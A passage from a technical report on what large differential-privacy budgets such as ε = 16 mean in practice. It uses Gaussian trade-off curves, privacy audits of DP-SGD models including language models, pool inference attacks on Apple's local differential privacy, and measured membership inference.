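| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 0.3% | 90% |
| 1 in a billion | 2.7 in a billion | 3 in a million | 0.9% |

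Suppose an attacker searches a million people, exactly one of whom is in the dataset. An attack at the limit for ε = 16 finds that person and falsely accuses 0.11 others on average, so about 90% of its accusations are correct. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) measures the same effect by the ratio of the probability of membership after the attack to the probability before it. Pure differential privacy (the kind with δ = 0) also limits this ratio to e^ε. The ratio is about 900,000 in this example, whereas at ε = 1 it could not exceed 2.7.

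### What Gaussian noise adds

The limits so far apply to every mechanism with a given ε, including the worst. Some mechanisms, such as those that add Gaussian noise, leak much less.

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients with a certain diagnosis, after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.344. The attacker knows that the target has the diagnosis and that exactly 400 other patients do. The true count is therefore 401 if the target was a patient and 400 if not. If both are equally likely, the attacker's best rule is to guess "member" when the published number is above 400.5. The guess is wrong only when the noise shifts the number more than half a unit in the wrong direction, which happens 7.3% of the time, so the attacker is right 92.7% of the time.

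An attacker who wants to be surer can guess that the person was a patient only when the released number is above 401.06. This happens in 0.1% of releases if the person was not a patient and in 43% if they were.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, turned this comparison into a general measure. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if detecting a record is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a number came from a bell curve centred at 0 or from one centred at μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. For one release with Gaussian noise, μ = 1/σ, where σ is the noise multiplier. The best attack at each false-positive rate then has

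TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This is the Gaussian trade-off curve. The best accuracy from even odds is Φ(μ/2).

Each μ corresponds to a whole family of (ε, δ) pairs, linked by an exact formula:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

An analyst calibrates the noise by fixing ε and δ and solving this numerically for μ. The results for δ = 10^-5 follow.

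| | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier σ | 3.73 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| μ | 0.27 | 1.67 | 2.91 |
| Best balanced accuracy, from (ε, δ) alone | 73.1% | 99.97% | 99.99999% |
| Best balanced accuracy, with Gaussian noise | 55.3% | 79.8% | 92.7% |
| Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, from (ε, δ) alone | 0.27% | 99.97% | 99.99999% |
| Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, with Gaussian noise | 0.24% | 7.7% | 42.7% |

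The exact formula matters at large ε because the older textbook rule, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, fails there, as *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) points out. At ε = 1 the rule gives σ = 4.84, which is more noise than necessary. At ε = 16 it gives σ = 0.303, which is too little, and the true δ is about 3.4 in 10,000, or about 34 times the intended value.

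As with the census tables, an attacker facing Gaussian noise almost never gets evidence strong enough to match an ε of 16. Suppose the one-in-a-million target really is in the data. A typical release with σ = 0.344 multiplies the attacker's odds by about 68, which raises the attacker's estimate to about 68 in a million. Only about one release in 40,000 would raise it to 90% or more.

That is still weak protection by the standards of Dong and colleagues, who devised the measure. They consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline, and call μ = 3 "basically non-private" because an attacker can hold both the false-positive and false-negative rates to 7%. A single Gaussian release at ε = 16 has a μ of almost exactly 3.

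Telemetry that uses pure differential privacy doesn't get this benefit. For a yes/no answer under randomised response at ε = 16, the smallest μ that bounds the leak is about 10.4. Although the count and the yes/no answer have the same ε, an attacker guesses wrong once in 14 tries for the count and once in 8.9 million for the answer.

### Thousands of sampled steps

DP-SGD makes one release per step, thousands in all. If a step skips the target, its output holds no evidence, and the attacker does no better than chance. With a sampling probability of q, the curve for a single step is therefore a weighted average:

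TPR = (1 − q) × FPR + q × Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + 1/σ).

With q = 1%, even a step with almost no noise would expose barely 1% of members at a low false-positive rate.

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) describes the attacker's task over a whole run of T steps. The attacker receives T noisy numbers. If the target is not in the data, every number is pure noise. If the target is in the data, each number has a probability q of being shifted up by one unit, and the attacker does not know which ones were shifted. The attacker's evidence is the sum of T small contributions.

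Sums of many small independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, and the same happens here. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) uses this central limit theorem to approximate a whole training run by a single Gaussian curve, with

μ ≈ q × √(T × (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

This formula gives μ ≈ 0.25 for the run of 10,000 steps described earlier, with q = 0.01 and σ = 4. At δ = 10^-5, that corresponds to an ε of about 0.95, compared with 1.26 from the moments accountant. But the approximation can underestimate ε, and newer accountants compute the curve numerically.

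Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, applied such an accountant to an image classifier that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and δ = 10^-5. Training took 2,000 steps, with a noise multiplier of 9.4 and batches of about a third of the data. A Gaussian curve with μ = 1.57 fits the accountant's result almost perfectly, and the approximate formula gives μ = 1.56. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the curve limits the attacker's true-positive rate to 61%, while ε and δ alone limit it only to 99.95%.

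These limits are close to what the worst-case attacker can achieve. Gomez and colleagues note that privacy audits come close to the bounds computed by privacy accountants when the auditor can choose the entire training dataset, often a bizarre one. Attacks on models trained with ordinary data fall much further short of those bounds.

The Gaussian curve does not fit every run. Gomez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that it fits well when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and there are at least 400 steps. Large-batch training can meet both conditions at ε = 16. The CIFAR-10 run's batch size and number of steps, for example, give a noise multiplier of about 5. But the 10,000-step run with q = 0.01 would need a multiplier below 1, and the attacker's evidence would then come mostly from the few steps that included the target. An analyst can still find the smallest μ whose guarantee holds for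 such a run, but that μ may overstate how much the run leaks.

### Reconstruction, attributes and re-identification

Membership is a single yes-or-no fact, and for many datasets it isn't secret. Most adults are known to be in the census, for example, so the harm would come from learning what someone's record contains. The same curve also limits how well an attacker can learn that.

Suppose an attacker tries to guess the target's record from a trained model. If the training had left the record out, the model would contain no trace of it, and the attacker could succeed only at a baseline rate, such as one in ten for a shortlist of ten equally likely records. Now treat "the guess is correct" as the event S in the definition. Its probability without the record is the baseline, which takes the place of the false-positive rate. Its probability with the record can be no higher than the best true-positive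 rate at that false-positive rate. Under pure differential privacy, the limit is simply e^ε times the baseline, which at ε = 16 rules out very little unless the attacker has millions of possibilities to choose from. The Gaussian curve gives lower limits. For one release at δ = 10^-5 they are:

| Equally likely candidates | Blind guess | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 | Limit at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
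| 2 | 50% | 61% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 16% | 65% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.24% | 7.7% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 2.0% | 21% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.0004% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

The row for 10,000 matches an example from Hayes and colleagues. An attacker who wants a four-digit licence plate from a photo in the training data only has to pick the right one of 10,000 combinations, not reconstruct the car's pixels. At ε = 1 the noise makes a correct guess very unlikely, but at ε = 16 the worst-case attacker could guess correctly one time in five.

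The limit in the first row at ε = 16 is 99.8%, higher than the 92.7% for membership. A yes/no attribute can be easier to detect than a person's presence because changing a record can move a total twice as far as removing it.

Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, start from a tolerable risk and derive ε from it. They use the ratio of an attacker's odds of learning a sensitive fact when the person is in the data to the odds when the person is not. In their illustration, the data holder accepts a tenfold rise in this ratio if it starts very low, but only a doubling if the two odds start equal. Their guarantee covers adding or removing a record, so it can apply twice when the attacker compares two possible values, and the ratio can grow by a factor of up to e^(2ε). Limiting that growth to a doubling in every case requires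 an ε of about 0.35. An ε of 16 permits growth by a factor of 79 trillion.

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether an attack can reach the reconstruction limit. They gave the attacker ten candidate pictures, every noisy gradient and all the other training data. For each candidate, the attack computes the gradient the picture would have produced at each step and measures how well it lines up with the noisy gradients after subtracting the known examples' gradients. It then chooses the best match. On CIFAR-10, with every example used in every step, the attack's success came very close to the limit at ε = 1, 10 and 100. An earlier bound had not ruled out any level of success at ε = 10 or 100.

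The shortlist helps the attacker a great deal. Without one, the best attack that Hayes and colleagues tried had to reconstruct the image from scratch, and it began to work only at ε between 100 and 1,000 on simple images of handwritten digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Those figures are for one attack, and a better one might work at a lower ε.

They also found that two training runs with the same ε can differ in how well they resist reconstruction. Both runs had 100 steps, ε = 4 and δ = 10^-5, and the attacker again had ten candidates. With almost all the data in each step (q = 0.99), the limit on the attacker's success rate was about 35%, and the attack reached 32%. With 1% of the data in each step, the limit was about 20%, and the attack reached 15%. In the second setting, 37% of runs never use the target, so the attacker can only guess. In the rest, the attacker gets stronger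 evidence than in the first setting because less noise is added. The two runs have the same ε at that δ because ε depends on the rare cases with the strongest evidence.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved that the same limit covers three kinds of harm: reconstruction and attribute inference, both described above, and singling out. In singling out, the attacker finds a description that fits exactly one person in the data, such as the only Colombian woman over 60 who speaks Mandarin, which is a step towards re-identifying her. In all three cases the success rate cannot exceed the curve's true-positive rate at the attacker's baseline. For singling out, they found that the limit still gave some protection for ε between 10 and 20 and stopped doing so only near 35. At ε = 16,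 an attacker whose blind description fits the target once in 5,000 tries could succeed at most 26% of the time.

The state-level part of the 2020 census has ε = 10.6 at δ = 10^-10. A standard conversion from ε allows an attacker's success at inferring an attribute to rise by more than 99 percentage points over the baseline. A more careful method lowers that limit to 73 points, and using the full curve lowers it to 52.

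For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, Kulynych and colleagues put the possible gain in an attacker's accuracy below 0.001 percentage points. But even the raw data could add only 0.01 points, because guessing that nobody has the disease is already right 99.99% of the time. A better measure is how many of the sick an attacker could identify. On the same curve (μ ≈ 1.4), an attacker who wrongly flags one healthy person in 10,000 could correctly flag about 1% of those with the disease. In a population of a million, that would be one sick person among about a hundred healthy ones. Kulynych and colleagues warn that organisations could choose a flattering baseline to make a release appear safer than it is.

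Shortlists and baselines require someone to decide what the attacker already knows. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) estimates part of this from data. Its reconstruction bound for a DP-SGD deployment uses the sampling rate and noise multiplier of every run on the training data. The bound also depends on how unpredictable a record is, which the paper estimates from spare records.

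### Reporting the whole curve

Two runs with the same ε and δ can protect people differently, so the pair doesn't fully describe a run's protection. Gomez and colleagues want developers to report μ instead, or the whole curve of the attacker's error rates where μ fits badly. For their CIFAR-10 run, the curve implied by the single (ε, δ) pair differs from the true curve by up to 21.7 percentage points, while the curve for μ = 1.57 differs by 0.1 points.

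They also object that ε values at different δ are not comparable, and conventions tie δ to dataset size. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10^-9 has μ = 1.26, while one with ε = 6 at δ = 10^-5 has μ = 1.31, so the mechanism with the larger ε is more private. Values of μ are comparable across datasets. With the budget that the Census Bureau published in August 2022, the census algorithm has μ = 2.70. That allows a worst-case attacker a balanced accuracy of about 91%, or a true-positive rate of about 35% at 0.1% false positives, slightly below the values in the ε = 16 column of the calibration table.

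The proposal also has a practical benefit, because an organisation that overestimates the risk will add more noise than it needs. Kulynych and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, and required that no reconstruction attack gain more than 15 points over its baseline. Using the full curve instead of an older bound, they needed about 20% less noise, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%. The budget was tight, with an ε of roughly 1.5 if the curve is Gaussian.

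A single μ describes some mechanisms poorly. Randomised response has a curve with sharp corners, and any Gaussian curve that bounds it overstates the leak at low false-positive rates. If the only proven guarantee for a mechanism is one (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero, no finite μ is safe, because the mechanism might reveal a record outright with probability δ. In such cases Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available along with the usual ε.

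*On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) suggests μ = ε/5 as a cautious equivalent of a pure ε, based on values of ε up to 2. It matches the two by how far each lets an attacker raise the true-positive rate above the false-positive rate. Comparing true-positive rates at a fixed false-positive rate also gives a pure-ε equivalent for the Gaussian release at ε = 16 and δ = 10^-5. The equivalent is 4.3 at a false-positive rate of 1%, 6.1 at 0.1%, and 9.1 at 0.001%. Most of the gap between these values and 16 comes from accusations so rare that only an attacker with a very large number of targets could use them.

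Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, doubts that ε deserves so much attention. She argues that privacy risk is hard to estimate by any method, and that complaints about ε push organisations towards weaker protection, such as removing names from records. She adds that intuition from simple cases usually exaggerates the risk. For example, a phone that reports one of 3,790 emoji by randomised response needs an ε of 9.33 to send the true emoji 75% of the time, the same share as the fair-coin survey with ε = 1.1. At ε = 16, however, the phone would send the true emoji 99.96% of the time.

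Cyffers also recommends reading ε through an attacker's error rates, so she and the advocates of the curve disagree less about the mathematics than about whether using ε as a headline figure causes harm. *We Need a Standard* (2025) reports that experts wanted a privacy label to include the privacy unit, the mechanism and its settings, the results of actual attacks, and an explanation of what the numbers mean, as well as ε and δ.

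## Why real attackers usually fall short of the guarantee's limit

The limits at ε = 16 apply to an attacker with every possible advantage, and few real attackers have them all. People who defend large budgets usually argue that attackers don't know everyone else's records, see only the finished model or its answers, and can't plant records of their own, and that ordinary data are easier to protect than the worst possible dataset. All four claims are reasonable for many models trained with DP-SGD, but almost none of them helps a person whose phone sends noisy reports to its manufacturer every day.

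### Attackers who do not know the other records

In the earlier example of a hospital that publishes a noisy count of patients, the attacker was right 92.7% of the time because they knew that exactly 400 other patients had the diagnosis. If the attacker knows that number only roughly, with a standard deviation of 10, their best accuracy falls to about 52%. This uncertainty hides the target far better than the hospital's own noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.344.

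The extra protection can disappear if the hospital publishes a second noisy count just after it admits the target. If no other patient with the diagnosis has come or gone, the attacker can subtract the first count from the second, which cancels out the other 400 people. The attacker is then right about 85% of the time.

Lowy and colleagues turned the attacker's ignorance into a formal standard, practical membership privacy. It starts from a parent set X of 2n people, such as the customers of a health insurer, and a random half of them make up the dataset D. The attacker knows who is in X and how the mechanism M works, but not which half went into D. The mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-practical membership privacy for X if, for every person x in X and every set S of possible outcomes,

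Pr[M(D) ∈ S | x ∈ D] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D) ∈ S | x ∉ D] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged.

Differential privacy requires its limit to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets. Here the probabilities also cover the random choice of D, so they average over everything the attacker does not know. The guarantee is also specific to one parent set, so a mechanism may protect one population well and another badly. With δ = 0, an attacker of this kind guesses membership correctly with probability at most 1/(1 + e^−ε). The same formula applies to the worst-case attacker, so the two kinds of ε are easy to compare.

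Any mechanism with ε-differential privacy also has practical membership privacy at the same ε or a smaller one. The reverse is not true. Lowy and colleagues construct a mechanism with an ε of 0.69 under practical membership privacy but no finite ε under differential privacy.

They also studied the exponential mechanism, which picks one item from a list and favours items that fit the data well. For some populations, the mechanism has a practical ε of only 0.1 when its ε is 7.5. A worst-case attacker might be right 99.9% of the time, but the practical attacker would be right at most 52.5% of the time.

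### Easy data and awkward data

The simulations behind that result used parent sets of only 12 records, six of which went into the data, because the calculation has to cover every dataset that the attacker thinks possible. Choosing six records from 12 already gives 924 possible datasets. Lowy and colleagues expect larger datasets to be safer still, because the attacker would be uncertain about more people.

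One of these simulations separates the effect of the attacker's ignorance from the effect of easy data. The records were single numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mechanism had ε = 28.5. Counting only datasets from this population lowered ε to 5 for an attacker who knew all the other records, and to 2.14 for one who did not. Most of the reduction came from the data. An ε of 2.14 still allows an attacker to be right up to 89% of the time, compared with 52.5% in the headline case.

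Lowy and colleagues also simulated Gaussian noise on the average of 100 records from a population of 200. A mechanism whose ε within the population was 10 had a practical ε below 0.9, which limits the attacker to about 71% accuracy. This simulation used δ = 0.01, which is 1/n. The usual advice is to keep δ well below that.

The practical ε is a larger fraction of the formal one when the population is more varied, because a varied population is more likely to contain an outlier whom the attacker can pick out. In the simulations with Gaussian noise, the fraction also rose with the number of values in each record and with the budget itself. A reduction found at ε = 5 or 10 therefore does not necessarily hold at 16.

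When Lowy and colleagues multiplied two of the 12 records by 100, a mechanism with ε = 10 had a practical ε of only 0.123. This protection depends on the attacker not knowing whether either outlier is in the data, and so being unable to separate their influences. An attacker who knows whether one is present can allow for it and detect the other, and attackers are most likely to have this knowledge about people as conspicuous as these outliers.

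Lowy and colleagues offer their standard as a way to interpret differential privacy and advise against replacing differential privacy with it. An attacker's uncertainty shrinks as organisations publish more, as it did with the hospital's second count, so the composition rule does not apply to practical losses. Lowy and colleagues simulated picking an item from a list and averaging numbers, but not training a neural network.

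### How an audit measures leakage

For neural networks, most of the evidence comes from privacy audits, in which researchers attack a training procedure and calculate the smallest ε consistent with their success. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out the general method:

1. The auditor chooses a dataset and one extra record, the canary.
2. For each run, a coin flip decides whether the canary goes into the data, and the auditor runs the mechanism.
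3. The attacker gives each output a score for how strongly it suggests that the canary was there.
4. The auditor sets a threshold for the scores and counts the attacker's false positives and false negatives.
5. A statistical confidence interval turns these counts into the highest error rates that are still plausible.
6. The auditor converts those rates into a lower bound on ε.

The conversion rearranges the limit that differential privacy places on attacks. If the true-positive rate (TPR) can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate (FPR) plus δ, then

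ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If an audit's lower bound on ε exceeds the developer's claimed ε, that is evidence that the mechanism breaks its guarantee, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains. A bound far below the claimed ε is harder to interpret, because the guarantee may be pessimistic, the attack may be weak, or the auditor may have run too few trials.

An early audit, *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021), shows how much the number of trials matters. It attacked CIFAR-10 image classifiers trained with ε = 4 and δ = 10^-5. The attacker used only the finished model's error on one ordinary picture, and identified 1.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Taken at face value, those rates imply an ε of at least 2.1. But 0.2% is about two mistakes in 1,000 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be several times higher. At 95% confidence, the audit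 could show only that ε was at least 0.31.

Even an attack that succeeded in all 1,000 trials could not have proved an ε above 5.60. By the same calculation, proving ε = 16 would take about 33 million error-free trials, and each trial requires training a model.

*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using the known shape of the noise. For a single Gaussian release, one pair of error rates determines the whole trade-off curve, including the rare events that the auditor never observes. Suppose an attack finds 94.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 10%. The general conversion, applied to both kinds of error, gives a lower bound of only 2.9 for ε. If the noise is Gaussian, the same two rates imply μ = 2.91, which corresponds to ε = 16 at δ = 10^-5. In one comparison, the general method needed 100 million observations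 to reach the true value, while the Gaussian method came close with 1,000.

Auditing also catches software bugs. One faulty program clipped the average gradient of the batch instead of each example's gradient, and its developer would have reported ε = 1.27. The audit showed that the true value was above 35.

### Attackers who see every update

The standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees the noisy update at every step. In their 2021 audit, Nasr and colleagues tested six attackers. The weakest could only query the finished model, while the strongest saw every update, inserted gradients of their choice and controlled the whole dataset. Only the strongest matched the guarantee's limit. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, an attacker who saw every update and could insert gradients demonstrated leakage equivalent to an ε below 1, although the guarantee was 8.

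The 2023 audit overturned the claim that ordinary data are easier to protect from attackers with this much access, which the earlier result had seemed to support. Nasr and colleagues inserted a gradient that was nonzero in only one coordinate, where it was as large as clipping allowed. They then measured how far each noisy update pointed in that direction. Other examples contribute almost nothing along this coordinate, so the attacker only has to tell a bell curve centred at 0 from one centred at 1. On CIFAR-10 with a guarantee of ε = 8, they used this attack to establish a lower bound on ε of about 7.1.

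The 2023 audit's strongest statistical method also gave lower bounds of 13.8 to 15.1 at ε = 16. These bounds were about the same for pictures and shopping records, and slightly higher for random pixels with random labels. Easy data therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker who could choose a gradient. The auditors measured the leakage at each step and calculated the total by composition, so the experiment confirms the analysis of the steps but does not show a single attack on a finished model reaching 15.

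Such an attacker is rare but can exist in federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model by sending updates to a server. Each participant receives intermediate versions of the model, and a malicious one can send any gradient it likes. A more realistic attacker can insert training examples but not raw gradients. Nasr and colleagues still found nearly tight bounds for this attacker at ε below 10 with one type of network, but the bounds were much looser for a smaller network trained on the same pictures.

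### Attackers who see only the finished model

Most people who use a model never see its training. To test this case, Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it, all at ε = 8, and compared the models' confidence in the canary's label. The canary was a blank picture or a mislabeled one. The largest lower bound on ε was about 1.6, on CIFAR-10. The method could have shown an ε as high as 44 with this many models, so the low figure is not due to the number of trials.

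The same attack detected much less leakage on the other datasets and networks, and none on random data. The model that leaked most was also the most accurate. It classified more than 70% of test pictures correctly, while a smaller network and the model trained on the shopping data were both below 50%. A model that learns little from its data has little to leak, so an audit of an inaccurate model is weak evidence of how much an accurate one would leak.

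Recent audits of finished models have found similar or smaller values. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) audited image classifiers at budgets from 1 to 8. With ordinary pictures as canaries, all the lower bounds on ε were below 0.5, even at ε = 8. Pictures designed to leave a trace in the trained model gave higher bounds at the larger budgets.

Language models show the same gap. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) audited Gemma 2, a Google language model fine-tuned on conversations, using tokens that never occur in the training data as canaries. Its results differed little from those for image classifiers. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated an ε of only 0.09 for Pythia-1b, a small open model trained at ε = 5.

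| Audit | What the attacker sees | Test record | Stated ε | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Every update | Chosen gradient | 16 | 13.8 to 15.1 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Finished model | Blank or mislabelled picture | 8 | 1.6 at most |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2021 | Finished model's answers | Ordinary picture | 4 | 0.31 |
| *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* | Finished model | Ordinary pictures | 8 | Below 0.5 |
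| *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* | Finished model | Identifiers in the text | 5 | 0.09 |

These audits used different statistical methods and numbers of trials, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the gap between the top row and the others is too large for those differences to explain.

### Planted records and weak tests

The fourth claim, that attackers cannot plant records, is weaker than it looks. Anyone can post text on a website that a company later collects. Auditors also use planted records to represent real people with unusual data, such as the only member of a minority group in a medical dataset. Those people's records are in the data without anyone planting them.

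The quality of an audit therefore depends on its canaries. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models on emails from the energy company Enron. They generated canaries by having a language model write office emails with its randomness turned up, which produced unusual but readable text. For each canary, the attacker compared the probabilities that the model gave the text before and after fine-tuning.

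In one experiment they trained a model on each canary once and added almost no noise, with a noise multiplier of 1/256. Even under favourable assumptions, the formal guarantee had μ ≈ 572, which corresponds to an ε above 160,000. Five existing kinds of canary, including random words and real emails, revealed no worrying leak, so an auditor using only those would have approved a model with no meaningful guarantee. Only the new canaries crossed the threshold set by Mitchell and colleagues, equivalent to finding 75% of members at a false-positive rate of 25%.

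In the same experiment, Mitchell and colleagues also compared models after the same number of steps, with clipping in both cases, and found that this tiny amount of noise greatly reduced the leak. This gives some support to large budgets, because noise seems to help in practice even when there is far too little of it to produce a useful ε.

Clipping without noise is much less dependable. Nasr and colleagues trained image classifiers with clipping alone and proved that ε was at least 23 to 41, depending on the clipping length. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) compared clipping with full DP-SGD on four language models of one to two billion parameters in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers into the fine-tuning data, some once and others up to 50 times. The attacker knew the text that came before each one and asked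 the model to complete it.

With ordinary training, two of the four models leaked at least half of the values that appeared ten times in their training data. Clipping raised the number of repetitions needed to 20 for one model and 50 for the other. With DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 10^-5, the attacker recovered nothing from any of the four models, even after 50 repetitions.

The attack recovered none of the 80 values that occurred in 50 training examples, which is far better protection than the guarantee requires. The budget covers one example, so for a value that occurs in 50, the group privacy theorem gives an ε of 250, too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. But with only 80 values and a single run, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. Recovering a whole phone number is also much harder than detecting that it was in the data, so the result does not rule out membership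 inference.

Keeping the model secret and releasing only the text it writes reduces the risk further but does not remove it. Mitchell and colleagues used models fine-tuned without noise to write 100,000 emails, then trained a second model on those emails. The second model still gave higher probabilities to canaries in the original models' training data and could complete some of them, although it leaked much less than the original models.

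### Apple's repeated reports

Local differential privacy removes most of these practical obstacles for attackers. The collector sees every report directly and doesn't need to know about other records, because each report depends on only one person. Lowy and colleagues prove that for a dataset of one record, practical membership privacy and differential privacy are equivalent, up to a factor of two in δ. With ε = 4 or 8 per report, the remaining obstacles are the randomness of the reports and any difficulty the collector has in linking them.

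Gadotti, Annamalai and colleagues (2022), in *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy*, tested what a collector could learn by linking a user's reports. They attacked count mean sketch, the method described earlier in which Apple's software turns an emoji or website into a row of 1,024 marks and flips some of them. The attacker sorts items into groups, or pools, and tries to infer which pool the user chooses most often, rather than which item each report contains. The attack uses Bayes' rule to combine the evidence from all the user's reports, and it also produces a measure of confidence in the answer.

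In the emoji test, the pools were six skin tones, each with 228 emoji, and each report had ε = 4. In the website test, the pools were five groups of news sites, 60 sites in total, arranged by political leaning from left to right, and each report had ε = 8. Gadotti and colleagues simulated 150,000 users for each test, with one report a day for 7, 30, 90 or 180 days. The stronger of their two attackers also knew roughly how popular each item was. Apple would know this too, because the system's purpose is to estimate popularity.

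After a week, the stronger attacker correctly guessed the skin tone of 29% of users, compared with 17% for random guessing. After 180 days, the figure was 64%. The attack's confidence scores were accurate, so an attacker could choose easy targets. After 90 days, its guesses were all correct for the 5% of users with the highest confidence scores.

The website attack was even stronger. After 90 days, the attacker was right about 91% of the users who spent a fifth of their visits on news sites and mostly chose sites from one political group. For users with more varied reading, accuracy fell to 40%. Gadotti and colleagues also ran the attack on the unprotected website data, and after 90 days the attacker's overall score was almost the same with or without the noise.

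Because websites share positions, a single report is ambiguous, but the sharing did little to protect linked reports. The phone randomly reassigns sites to positions for each report, so the overlaps average out. When Gadotti and colleagues removed the sharing, the attack performed almost exactly as before.

Simulated users may behave more predictably than real ones, so the researchers repeated the emoji test with the emoji that about 18,000 people had used on Twitter. The attacker was right about more than half of them after seven emoji. For the fifth of users about whom the attacker was most confident, precision was 61% after seven emoji and 82.5% after 180. Most users rarely chose emoji that come in different skin tones, but the others usually kept to one tone, which made them easy to classify.

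The attack requires the collector to link one person's reports over weeks or months. If Apple discards identifiers, as it says it does, an attacker has only a single report at a time. Gadotti and colleagues, like Korolova, object to relying on that promise, and add that a company could discard identifiers for years and then start keeping them for one person. Their study shows what Apple's parameters allow but contains no evidence that anyone has carried out the attack.

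### What a smaller epsilon would cost Apple

Gadotti and colleagues then varied the per-report ε in the website test. The table gives results for the weaker attacker, who does not know which sites are popular. The score summarises how often the attack is right across all confidence thresholds, and random guessing scores 0.20. The last two columns give the average percentage error in the collector's estimates of each item's popularity, excluding the least popular fifth of items.

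| ε per report | Attack score, 7 reports | 30 reports | 180 reports | Popularity error, 100 million reports | Popularity error, 1 billion reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1,850% | 562% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 175% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 40% | 19% |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 19% | 14% |

At ε = 0.1, the attack revealed nothing even after 180 reports, although the ε values add up to 18. Gadotti and colleagues regard a total of 18 as giving virtually no theoretical protection, and conclude that a large total can be safe in practice. This is partly because simple addition greatly overstates the combined privacy loss from many small losses. Suppose a phone answered the same yes/no question 180 times by randomised response at ε = 0.1. An attacker who saw every answer would infer the true one about 75% of the time, whereas a single answer at ε =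 18 would be almost certain to be true. The protection at a total near 16 can therefore differ greatly depending on whether the total comes from two reports at ε = 8 or 160 at ε = 0.1.

The smaller budgets that stopped the attack also made the statistics much less accurate. With 100 million reports, cutting ε from 8 to 1 raised the average error from 19% to 175%. Collecting ten times as many reports reduced the error at ε = 1 to 58%, still three times the error at ε = 8 with 100 million. The error falls roughly with the square root of the number of reports, so matching ε = 8 would take nearly ten billion reports at ε = 1. The average weights errors on rare and common items equally, so it overstates the loss of accuracy for a company that only wants to know the few most popular items.

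## Measured membership inference against models trained with large budgets

Audits with specially designed records measure how much a training procedure can leak about someone unusual, while attacks on ordinary training records measure what an attacker would learn about typical people in the data. In most of the experiments below, DP-SGD with a budget between 8 and 50 reduced these attacks to roughly the level of guessing, even though the formal guarantee at such budgets rules out very little. Few of the experiments used ε = 16. *Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019) is the main exception, and it also gives the clearest warning against large budgets.

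In all of these studies, the privacy guarantee covers single training records, such as one picture, one news article or one hospital visit. Someone who contributed several records has a weaker guarantee than the stated ε.

### The gap between the guarantee and the measurements

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, trained models at budgets from ε = 0.01 to 1,000, with δ = 10^-5, and counted the members (training records) that an attacker could identify. They used CIFAR-100, which contains pictures of 100 kinds of object, and Purchase-100, which contains shopping records from customers grouped into 100 buying styles. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers on 10,000 records from each dataset. The attacker knew the model's average error on its training data and labelled a record as a member if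 the model's error on it was lower. The test used 20,000 records, half of them members.

Without noise, the neural network classified every CIFAR-100 training picture correctly but only 16.8% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised its data. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attack found 7,349 of the 10,000 training pictures. When the network was trained with DP-SGD, the attack found 185 at ε = 50 and 108 at ε = 10. Logistic regression memorised much less, and the attack found 704 members of its training set without noise, 445 at ε = 50 and 329 at ε = 10.

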